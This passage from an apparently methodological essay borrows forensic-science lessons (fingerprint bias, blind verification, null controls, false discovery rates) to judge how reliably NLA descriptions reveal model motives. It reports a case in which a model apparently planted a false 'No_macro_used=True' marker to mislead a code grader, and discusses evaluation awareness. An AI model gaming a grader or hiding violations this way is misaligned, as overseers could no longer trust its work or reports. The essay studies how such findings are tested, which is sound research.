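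The Inspector General nonetheless found no compelling evidence that knowing the first answer had misled the verifier, who left no notes and declined an interview. An important reason was that an outside expert appointed by the court, who had no office loyalty to the FBI, had also matched the print to Mayfield. But this expert knew what the FBI had concluded, and he later said that after he found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Because he had reason to expect a match, his mistake does not show that a blind verifier would have made it too.

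When the examiners matched the fingerprint to Mayfield, they did not know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist. They knew both by mid-April, when Spanish police reported that the print was not his. The FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. The unit chief later admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of its own work if the suspect had been a washing-machine repairman. FBI agents arrested Mayfield in May, and he spent two weeks in custody.

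### Examiners who contradicted themselves

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield story to test whether context alone could change an examiner's conclusion. They recruited five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed in writing that they might be tested without their knowledge during the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

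A colleague then asked each examiner to look at the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information and judge only the prints. One declared a match again, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Four of the five examiners changed their answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. Dror and colleagues reply that the result would be serious even if they had tested 50 examiners and only these four had changed their minds, a rate of 8 percent. A greater weakness is that no examiner looked at an old pair again without the misleading story. Examiners sometimes disagree with themselves when given the same prints twice, as Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) point out in their review. Some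 of the four might therefore have changed their answers without the story, although ordinary inconsistency seems unlikely to explain three complete reversals out of five.

The story was also unusually strong, since it told the examiners the right answer. A larger but still small follow-up study gave six examiners eight pairs of prints each, with more ordinary context, and some examiners again contradicted their earlier conclusions. Kassin and colleagues call forensic experts' judgements "biasable", meaning psychological factors significantly influence them.

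Context affects judgments more when the evidence is ambiguous. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, students saw more matches among ambiguous fingerprints when the prints came with an emotional story, but the story had little effect on pairs that clearly matched or clearly did not. NLA descriptions contradict themselves and contain invented details, so their readers will mostly work with ambiguous evidence.

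### What forensic laboratories changed

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure designed to prevent the kind of reinterpretation that happened in the Mayfield case. The examiner first studies only the crime-scene evidence and records what is there, then receives the suspect's sample and any other relevant information one piece at a time. The examiner may revise the first interpretation, but the original stays on file.

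The FBI adopted the most important part of this. By 2011, it required examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The 2006 report had suggested a weaker rule for database searches. An examiner could compare the candidates quickly and, only if one looked promising, put it aside and document the crime-scene print. This would have saved work when a search found nothing, but the examiner would already have seen the print most likely to cause bias.

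In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. This is hard to arrange if verifiers receive only matches, because they can guess the first examiner's conclusion. An FBI review team proposed one blind verification per case report. Each package would include decoy prints, and up to a tenth of the packages would contain no true match. The Inspector General's office objected that verifiers could tell which verification was the blind one and might take less care over the others. It recommended scattering non-matching pairs among all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them.

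The Houston Forensic Science Center slips test cases with known answers into ordinary casework in six disciplines, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Case managers stand between the police who request an analysis and the analysts who carry it out. This keeps biasing information away from the analysts and lets the center pass off an invented case as a real one. The tests cover the whole process, from the packaging of the evidence to the final report.

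Ulery and colleagues thought physical evidence would make secret tests difficult. The Houston laboratory introduced them without a large increase in its budget, although it has a dedicated quality division that smaller laboratories lack. At first, the program mainly showed that the tests were feasible and exposed weak points in how the laboratory handled evidence. Error rates for each discipline were to follow as test cases accumulated. Researchers who study examiners have also worried that secret tests would violate informed consent, but the advance agreement that Dror and colleagues used largely solves this problem.

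### Readers who already know the story

Someone who runs an NLA on a suspicious transcript has usually read the transcript. They know what the model did wrong, may already have a theory about why, and often choose which tokens to examine.

In the macro case, one description of the line *No_macro_used=True* included the words "compliance marker... to signal to potential checkers". If the script had avoided macros, this would be an innocent account of the line's purpose. It suggests deception only to a reader who knows that the script used macros. A fingerprint examiner can similarly interpret a blurred ridge in whichever way fits the suspect.

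Invented details also let readers be selective. A reader can use the transcript to catch false claims about the text, but not false claims about the model's motives. The reader may then discard the details that turn out to be false and keep the suspicion that fits the expected answer, much as the FBI examiners did with pore-sized marks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not been planning to deceive anyone. That interpretation is reasonable, and attribution graphs supported the idea that the model was relying on an answer it had worked out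 earlier. But a reader who expected deception could have quoted the same descriptions as proof of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no test in which people interpreted NLA descriptions without knowing which transcripts they came from. Auditing games hide the secret from the investigators but let them see nearly everything else, so one cannot tell from the results how much of a reading comes from the tool and how much from the model's visible behavior. The image experiments by Borowski and colleagues are a better precedent, because participants had to predict how a unit would respond without knowing the right answer.

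The tool can also receive a hint, because an activation oracle answers a question and the question may suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles made up an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

An NLA's verbalizer receives no such question, but it isn't neutral either. Its first training examples came from asking Claude to guess at a model's thoughts, using a prompt that the researchers say "deliberately leads the witness". They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases, which they tried to reduce by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, but they did not study the biases carefully.

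### A protocol for blind readings

A developer could adapt the forensic remedies with one coordinator and two readers:

1. **Fix the question.** Before anyone runs the tool, the coordinator writes down the claim to test, the rule for choosing tokens and what would count as support for the claim.
2. **Add controls.** The coordinator mixes the suspicious transcripts with others that lack the suspected property, including some close lookalikes. Software runs the tool on all of them with the same settings and shuffles the results.
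3. **Read the output alone.** The first reader receives every description but no transcripts. For each packet, the reader writes down what the descriptions seem to be about and then answers a fixed list of questions, only one of which concerns the suspected property. "Cannot tell" is an acceptable answer.
4. **Reveal the context in stages.** The coordinator locks the first answers, then shows the reader the text that came before the chosen tokens, the text that came after them, and finally the suspicion that prompted the investigation. The reader may change an answer at any stage but must record the change and the reason for it.
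5. **Start again.** A second reader repeats steps 3 and 4 without knowing what the first reader concluded.
6. **Publish everything.** The developer reports the answers from each stage, including those for the controls.

The reader describes the packet before seeing any questions, because a question about deception would suggest an answer. The reader also needs to receive all the descriptions, since a coordinator with a theory could pass on only the few that support it. For the same reason, the coordinator should not be the person who first suspected the model.

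Blinding will sometimes fail because NLA descriptions can quote the transcript or name its source. For example, when Opus 4.6 worked on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark. The coordinator should therefore ask readers, before showing them any context, to guess which packets are controls and explain how they could tell. If readers could identify the controls by their subject matter, the controls were too different from the real cases.

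### The macro finding, read blind

For the macro finding, the claim to test is that the model saw the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The coordinator could prepare 20 packets: one from the Mythos Preview transcript, nine from scripts that contain the same line but really avoid macros, and ten from unrelated code. If each line has ten tokens and each token has a 500-token description, the reader would have about 75,000 words to read, which would take roughly five hours.

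The reader might well flag the Mythos Preview packet without any context, because one of the published phrases is "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", which is hard to miss. But Anthropic's reading loses most of its support if the reader also finds several of the nine honest scripts deceptive. Even if the reader flags only the Mythos Preview packet, someone choosing at random among the ten similar packets would pick it a tenth of the time, so Anthropic would need more than one dishonest script to rule out luck.

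The reader might instead write that someone is going to check this code, and mention deception only after seeing that the script used macros. The log would then show that the reader got the motive from the transcript. Anthropic could still report that the activations carried information about checks, but it could not cite the activations as independent evidence of an intention to cheat.

The order in which the reader sees the context matters here because the false variable is at the top of the script. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations on that line cannot reflect code the model had not yet written, though they could reflect a plan to use macros or an earlier attempt in the same transcript. A reader who has seen only the preceding text can therefore better judge what those activations could reflect.

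Even when the person is blinded, the verbalizer can still infer a motive that the activations do not contain. The honest scripts would not reveal this error, because they contain no violation that could suggest a motive. One check would be to give the model the dishonest script as somebody else's work. If the verbalizer still wrote about tricks and cheating, its phrases might show only that the model understood the purpose of such a line.

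### Whether a reader can do without context

Researchers who use these tools could object that the output makes little sense without the transcript. Many descriptions concern which word is likely to come next, and a reader without the text cannot recognise an invented quotation. The objection is partly right, because a blind reader will miss things that an informed one would notice. A developer should therefore not treat a blind reading that finds nothing as evidence that a model is safe.

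But the protocol only delays the context, and researchers can still read transcripts and descriptions together when looking for ideas. This worked well when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the descriptions presented one user as a Russian speaker long before the model replied in Russian. They doubt they would have thought to ask a tool about this. The idea led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

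Another check of the pattern left little room for expectations to interfere. Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, software counted how often the descriptions named the language the model would switch to and how often they named other foreign languages. References to the others stayed near zero. Someone still had to choose which words to count, but after that, no one's opinion could affect the totals. Claims about motives are harder to test this way, because a description can imply an intention to deceive without using any particular word.

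A fingerprint examiner should judge the prints without knowing the context of the case, even though context is evidence and a good investigator uses all the evidence. Dror's examiners had some reason to believe a colleague who told them that the prints did not match. But a court wants an examiner to say what the prints show, because it can hear the other evidence for itself. If that evidence has already shaped the examiner's answer, the court counts it twice. A developer makes the same mistake by citing both a model's suspicious behavior and a reading influenced by that behavior as if they were separate evidence.

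### Whether an automated grader is blind

Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness avoid some of these problems by using a language model to grade the descriptions. The model grades each description separately, so earlier descriptions in a transcript cannot influence later grades. It also has no career interests or relationships with colleagues that could bias its grades.

However, the grader's instructions explicitly ask about evaluation awareness. People who knew the hypothesis wrote those instructions and had to decide what counted as awareness. On a multilingual exam benchmark, for example, the grader counted a mention of "MMLU-style question conventions" as awareness of a test, but not a mention of a "Nigerian exam answer in progress". This distinction is defensible, since only the first phrase refers to an AI benchmark, but a different team might have chosen another criterion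 and measured a different amount of awareness.

The grader can also sometimes tell from a description which test it came from, and a grader that recognises a famous safety test may be more inclined to find awareness in a vague phrase. The 97 percent agreement between the grader and two of the paper's authors does not rule this out, because the authors could have recognised the same tests. Their marks would be stronger evidence if they had worked without knowing the source of each description or the grader's verdict.

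Developers can measure this kind of bias in a grader much more easily than Dror and colleagues could in people. They could give the grader the same descriptions three times, once with a note that the transcript came from a safety test, once with a note that it came from an ordinary user, and once with no note. The grader would not remember its earlier answers, and the version without a note would be the control that the fingerprint experiment lacked. If the verdicts changed with the note, the developer would know that the note was influencing the grader as well as the description.

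## Controls that should find nothing

Blinding keeps a reader's expectations out of the answer, but a method can produce false findings even when nobody expects anything. A null control tests for this. Researchers run the whole method on something they know lacks the property, so any finding is an error. The clean models in an auditing game are null controls, but the best-known example comes from neuroscience.

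### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the photographs.

The analysis divides a brain into thousands of small cubes and tests each one. The signal in every cube fluctuates at random, and in a few cubes the fluctuations will line up with the photographs by chance. The salmon appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

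*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. Its first demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with its trained weights replaced by random numbers, so it has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They took the main directions in which these averages varied and checked whether any correlated with positive sentiment. Some passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold, as about one in 20 would by chance.

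Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations, but the researchers deliberately left out the correction to imitate the salmon study. Their second result is harder to dismiss. They trained a probe on the random model's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and it did better than chance on sentences that were not in its training data.

The probe could succeed because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". Its success would then reflect what the probe learned about film reviews, because the network only converts the words into numbers.

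### Comparing a trained model with random ones

A probe that beats a coin toss therefore shows little about what a model has learned. The paper proposes comparing the trained model with many randomized copies and repeating the full analysis on each. If *B* is the number of copies, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if training made no difference) is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

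If the trained model beats all 20 random copies, *p* is 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. With 100 copies, *p* can be as low as about 1 percent.

The researchers tried this with three kinds of information:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 randomized copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes tried to tell nouns from verbs and so on. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
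- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M, on their names. Here the randomized copies kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that a model looks up for each token before its layers do any work. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

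Real and random networks can therefore look alike on a crude measure and still differ on a finer one. The sentiment result also shows only that this test could not be used to attribute information about sentiment to BERT's training, not that BERT has no such information.

### Choosing the right null

A network with random weights is only one possible null. The paper suggests several others, and each answers a different question.

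| Null | What stays the same | What a clear difference from it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training matters to the finding |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Learned information about single tokens | The layers add something to the words |
| One block of layers reinitialized | The rest of the model | That block matters to the finding |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything the model had learned by then | Later training matters to the finding |
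| Shuffled labels | The model and its activations | The result depends on the real answers, and the analysis isn't just flexible enough to fit anything |

Most of these controls are easy to run. Researchers can reinitialize a block or shuffle labels without retraining the model, and 20 null runs are enough for a basic test. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

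For a system card, the most useful control may be a partly trained checkpoint. If Anthropic suspects that training taught a model to think about graders, it could run the same transcripts through a checkpoint from before that training. If descriptions of graders appeared just as often in readings of the checkpoint, that would count against the suspicion.

But a null control can also find nothing because the NLA fails on the control's activations. An NLA trained on the finished model may work poorly on an earlier checkpoint, whose activations encode the same information differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that probes fell to near chance after their model had trained for another 1,500 steps, although the information was still there. Anthropic would first have to show that the NLA could still describe ordinary things in the checkpoint, such as the topic of the text. For the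 same reason, feeding a finished NLA the activations of a random network is too easy a test. The NLA would probably produce nonsense, which would be little evidence about its errors on a real model.

### Convincing pictures and labels

Null controls have exposed problems in interpretability before. In the 2010s, researchers often explained an image classifier's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' trained weights with random ones and found that some kinds of map still looked plausible. People had been judging the maps by whether they made sense, but a map that traces the outline of a bird seems to explain the answer "bird" even if the network can no longer recognise birds.

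SAEs have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights. The SAEs still yielded features that seemed interpretable. This can happen because a random transformer preserves a good deal of information about which words it received. A feature that responds to one word is easy to label, and the label may be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned to do.

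The features of trained models may still be meaningful. A trained model might have a feature that responds to deception in any wording or language, while a random model has no obvious way to connect those passages. The share of features with a sensible label would not reveal that difference. A better measure would test whether features in each model respond to the same idea expressed in very different words.

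A label can also depend on which collection of texts the examples came from, as Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in the BERT experiment mentioned earlier. The top passages may resemble each other partly because each dataset covers a limited range of subjects. Researchers can guard against this by writing the label from one dataset and testing it on a second. They can also ask annotators to label random directions without telling them which ones are random. If annotators are equally confident in those labels, their confidence is not evidence that a label is correct.

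### Searching thousands of features

SAEs make the salmon study's problem worse because they offer so many features to test. If a researcher tests 10,000 irrelevant features and accepts any that pass a 1 percent threshold, about 100 will pass by chance. If 150 features pass in a real test of the same size, as many as two thirds of them may be false, and the researcher cannot tell which.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 10,000 features would then have to pass a threshold of one in a million. False findings become very rare, but the researcher will miss many real features with weaker signals.

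The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the *m* features.
2. Rank the features from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Choose a tolerable false discovery rate *q*, such as 10 percent.
4. Give the feature at rank *k* a cut-off of (*k* ÷ *m*) × *q*.
5. Find the lowest-ranked feature (the one with the largest *k*) whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, and accept it along with every feature ranked above it.

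Here is an invented example with ten features and *q* at 10 percent. The four features not shown have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | No |

The researcher accepts the first four features, including the third, because the fourth passed. All six would have passed an uncorrected 10 percent threshold, but only two would have passed with a Bonferroni correction.

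If all *m* features were irrelevant, about *m* × *p* of them would have a p-value of *p* or less. If *k* features actually do, the share of those *k* that are irrelevant is therefore at most about *m* × *p* ÷ *k*. The procedure sets its cut-offs to keep this estimate at or below *q*.

The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain favourable ways. SAE features often overlap, so the guarantee may not hold. The researcher must also count every test. Someone who searches five layers for 20 concepts, then corrects only for the features in the most promising search, has left out most of the tests that could have produced a false positive.

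### Knockoff features

Model-X knockoffs deal with overlapping features by giving each one a fake counterpart. In Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, the method works as follows:

1. Create a knockoff of every feature. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but the software generates them without seeing the labels (here, whether a film review is positive).
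2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight in the classifier from the size of the real feature's weight. Call the result *W*.
4. Find the smallest threshold *t* at which (1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) ÷ (number with *W* ≥ *t*) is no more than *q*.
5. Accept the features with *W* ≥ *t*.

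An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score below their knockoffs by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant features score above theirs by at least that margin.

Enkhbayar applied this to a small model, Pythia-70M. He took an SAE with 32,768 features at one layer and kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He accepted 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10 percent. He concluded that about a quarter of the 512 carried information about sentiment and the rest were noise or spurious correlations.

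The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because a feature can also miss the threshold if its signal is weak or if another feature carries the same information. Still, 203 of the 383 rejected features beat their knockoffs, which is close to the half expected if most were irrelevant. Enkhbayar also suggests that the features with the most negative scores are actively misleading, but under the method's own assumptions, some irrelevant features will score well below zero by chance.

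A larger worry is how he made the knockoffs. The guarantee requires a good model of how the features are distributed, and he used a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. SAE features are usually zero and otherwise positive, so a Gaussian fits them poorly, and the real false discovery rate could be above 10 percent. Even with perfect knockoffs, the test would show only that a feature is associated with sentiment in these reviews. The model may not use the feature, and a person may still mislabel it.

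Neither procedure applies directly to a person reading NLA descriptions for themes, because a theme has no p-value. The random-copy formula can supply one. A team could run the same search on 20 transcripts known to be innocent, take the most suspicious passage from each, and ask a blind reader to rank those 20 alongside the passage from the transcript under investigation. If that passage ranks as the most suspicious, the p-value is 1 in 21. This accounts for how hard the team searched, as long as it searched the innocent transcripts equally hard.

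### Verbalizers trained on false descriptions

An NLA's verbalizer is first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. If later training for reconstruction corrected bad guesses, the starting point would hardly matter. Two researchers tested this by starting verbalizers on deliberately bad guesses. They used Anthropic's published code and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only the instructions to Claude.

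They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it reliably, but the sentence disappeared within the first 12 percent of the reinforcement learning. In a second run, they told Claude to work a love of Carthage into everything it wrote, which should have been harder to remove. After 100 training steps, only 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. By the end, only two in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither praised Carthage, and one referred to Carthage College.

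This is a good result for NLAs. Descriptions in this setup are limited to 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removed it, and should tend to remove any other opinion unrelated to the activation.

In the third run, the researchers instead asked Claude for nonsense that was related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained the NLA as usual and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its claims about 1,000 new texts.

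| Starting descriptions | FVE after imitation | FVE at the end | True claims after imitation | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with nearly the same reconstruction score, although more than 99 percent of one's claims were false. The score alone would therefore have given almost no reason to choose the other. The normal NLA's claims also became less truthful as its score rose.

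One likely explanation is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false descriptions, even while inventing everything else. The researchers trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last word, and its FVE still reached 0.67. *some observations about nla explanations* reports a similar result for Google's Gemma 3 12B, where deleting the final paragraph damaged reconstruction far more than deleting the other two together.

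False details can also carry information. In tests on a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions were unsupported. Yet swapping them for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. The reconstructor had apparently learned what the wrong details stood for, as in the king-and-dynasty example from Šekrst and Geld. Adding a reward for details that appear in the text raised the share of supported details from 12 to 42 percent without reducing FVE, so an NLA doesn't need this many false details to reconstruct well.

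The experiment with false guesses has limits. It used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and the researchers published it as a forum post. An AI judge did all the marking and could check only claims about the text. Anthropic's own NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better on such claims, so the experiment's percentages shouldn't be applied to that NLA.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same general pattern in NLAs trained on three open models. As reconstruction improved during training, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common in all three. By the end, the text did not support 78 to 84 percent of claims. The figure was 76 to 93 percent in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. An AI model also made these judgements, but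 it was not the one used in the forum experiment.

### Descriptions written without the activation

Another control withholds the activation. A language model reads only the text and invents a description of what the target model might be thinking, which is then given to the reconstructor. According to a summary by the person who worked on Qwen 3.6-27B, a forum post reported that the activations could be reconstructed from such descriptions about as well as from a real verbalizer's. The summary is a single sentence and gives no scores, models or sample sizes, so it is weak evidence on its own.

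The experiment with false guesses includes a similar comparison, however. Claude wrote its normal guesses from the text alone, and a reconstructor trained on them reached an FVE of 0.61. The finished NLA reached 0.70, so guesses written without seeing any activations were enough to achieve most of that score.

Older tools have the same weakness. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined popular methods for turning activations into words and the datasets used to test them. They found that it was possible to do well on those tests without any access to the target model. The study predates Anthropic's NLAs, so it didn't test them.

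The control shows that a description can reconstruct an activation well even if it mentions only what a careful reader of the text would have guessed, because most of what an activation contains follows from the text. It does not show that verbalizers ignore activations. A verbalizer never receives the text, so whatever it gets right about a particular text must come from the activation or from a lucky guess.

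### Controls that NLAs pass

In *exploring generalization in nla s*, the right descriptions gave clearly better reconstructions across a wide range of layers than shuffled descriptions, which belonged to other texts. Shuffling would have made no difference if the verbalizers had written much the same thing for every activation.

Lek and colleagues made the swap harder by using pairs of texts that differed in one important respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An AI judge saw only a description and had to say who lent the book. Before reinforcement learning, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. After a few hundred training steps, it was typically three to 11 times as probable. The training therefore added real information to the descriptions, as well as false claims.

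Both happen in one of their examples. The text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name. The description invented three real names, all wrong, but correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name.

A further control used activations that no text had produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of words from an analogy so that the result should point to a missing word. A verbalizer might name that word only because one of the other words suggested it, so the researchers looked at cases where one input word's activation alone never led the verbalizer to the answer. The combined activation still did so in 77 to 82 percent of descriptions, which is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to the activation it receives.

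NLAs do much worse when the rival description is almost right. The test of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used only 35 such rivals, and the NLA's own reconstructor ranked the original higher 60 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 73 percent, so even this small advantage over guessing could be luck. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a larger test on the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, in which 1,517 specific claims were changed one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes clearly damaged the reconstruction. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because when the test was checked on a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28 percent of the time.

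Anthropic could test the macro finding by giving a language model the transcript up to the line *No_macro_used=True*, without the activations, and asking it many times what the other model was probably thinking. If these guesses mentioned misleading a checker as often as the verbalizer did, the verbalizer would have added little to what the transcript already suggested. Showing that the verbalizer's descriptions beat those of a random transcript would not be enough, because the finding rests on a few specific phrases about tricks and cheating.

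## Agreement between readers and independent replication

If a second person reads the verbalizer's descriptions of the line *No_macro_used=True* and also concludes that the model wanted to mislead a grader, it is less likely that the first reader was careless. But both people read the same descriptions, so if the descriptions include a motive the model didn't have, both are wrong. The evidence would be much stronger if another team reached the same conclusion about new transcripts with its own tools.

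People call a result "reproducible" or "replicated" when they mean any of four things:

- **Repeatability.** The same reader judges the same material twice and gives the same answer.
- **Reproducibility.** Different readers judge the same material and give the same answer.
- **A rerun.** Someone runs the original code on the original data and gets the original numbers.
- **Independent replication.** A new team tests the claim with its own tools and data.

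PCAST uses "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in these senses, but other authors do not. For example, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls an exact rerun a "replication" and a study under varied conditions a "reproduction".

### Examiners who agree and are wrong

In the follow-up to the FBI fingerprint study, examiners who saw the same pairs again repeated 89 percent of their matches and 90 percent of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". They also repeated 30 percent of their wrong exclusions, so examiners who recheck their own work will miss some of their mistakes.

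Firearms examiners were less consistent. The FBI's researchers sent them some of the same bullets and cartridge cases twice without telling them. The examiners answered on a five-point scale, with three grades of "inconclusive" between a match and an exclusion. For items from the same gun, examiners repeated their own answer 78 percent of the time, and two different examiners agreed 67 percent of the time. For items from different guns, the figures were 65 and 37 percent. Many disagreements were between a definite answer and an inconclusive one, so they reflect different thresholds for giving a definite answer more than contradictory conclusions.

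Poor agreement between readers is a bad sign, but readers can also agree and all be wrong. When the FBI used DNA to recheck its hair comparisons, nine pairs that examiners had called indistinguishable came from different people. Those hairs may really have looked alike. If so, the mistake was treating similar hairs as evidence of a single source, and other examiners would have agreed with the first without exposing it.

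A second examiner is most useful against mistakes that vary from person to person. In the fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examination would have caught all six. In the Mayfield case, three FBI examiners and the court's expert agreed on the wrong man. His print resembled the one from Madrid, and those who checked the match knew the earlier conclusion. Blind verification would have kept that conclusion from them, but the prints would still have looked alike. An invented motive in an NLA description poses the same problem as the resemblance between the prints, because every reader of the description will see it.

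### Correcting agreement for chance

Two readers can also agree often without having much skill. If a property is rare, they will agree on most items just by saying "no" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

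Suppose two readers check the same 1,000 descriptions for signs that the model suspects a test, and each flags 100. If they flagged at random, they would both say "no" to 81 percent of descriptions (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "yes" to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 percent by chance alone. The table shows two possible results.

| | 97% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers flag | 85 | 50 |
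| Only one reader flags | 30 | 100 |
| Neither flags | 885 | 850 |
| Kappa | (0.97 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.83 | (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, the readers agree on 90 percent of the descriptions overall, but on only 50 of the 150 that at least one of them flagged. A reader who flagged nothing would also agree with either of them 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported 97 percent agreement between two authors and their automated grader on 186 NLA descriptions, which means five or six disagreements. How good this is depends on how many of the descriptions suggested awareness of a test. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.94 if half did, 0.83 if a tenth did, and about 0.23 if only one in 50 did. These figures assume that the authors and the grader flagged the same share of descriptions. Publishing the four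 counts behind the percentage would let readers calculate the actual kappa.

Even a perfect kappa would measure agreement only on the last step, deciding whether a piece of text mentions a test. The check didn't cover whether the verbalizer would write the same thing again from the same activation, or whether a second verbalizer would produce a matching description. It also can't show whether the model suspected anything because, as the researchers say, the model's true belief is unobservable.

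Some of these gaps would take little work to fill. The team could have the verbalizer describe each of the 186 activations five more times and report how often the verdict changed. Two people could also mark the descriptions separately, and the team could report how often they agreed with each other and with the grader.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Reruns have a similar weakness, because code that contains a mistake will usually repeat it. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit in which the results are reproducible but the conclusion is wrong. Researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to spot possible heart attacks in short descriptions of patients. The auditors repeat the main experiments with fresh random seeds and get similar results, but then notice that the researchers had measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When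 the auditors measure how strongly the model prefers "urgent" to "not urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

One dispute concerned small networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining two things of a certain kind into a third. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Each shuffle is assigned a number, and the network receives the numbers of two shuffles and must output the number of the resulting shuffle.

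Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks sort shuffles into families called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place, and use these to narrow down the answer. Both papers passed peer review and looked credible. According to Lan and colleagues, a third paper, by Wu and colleagues (2025), was needed to show that each was partly right and that the two could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

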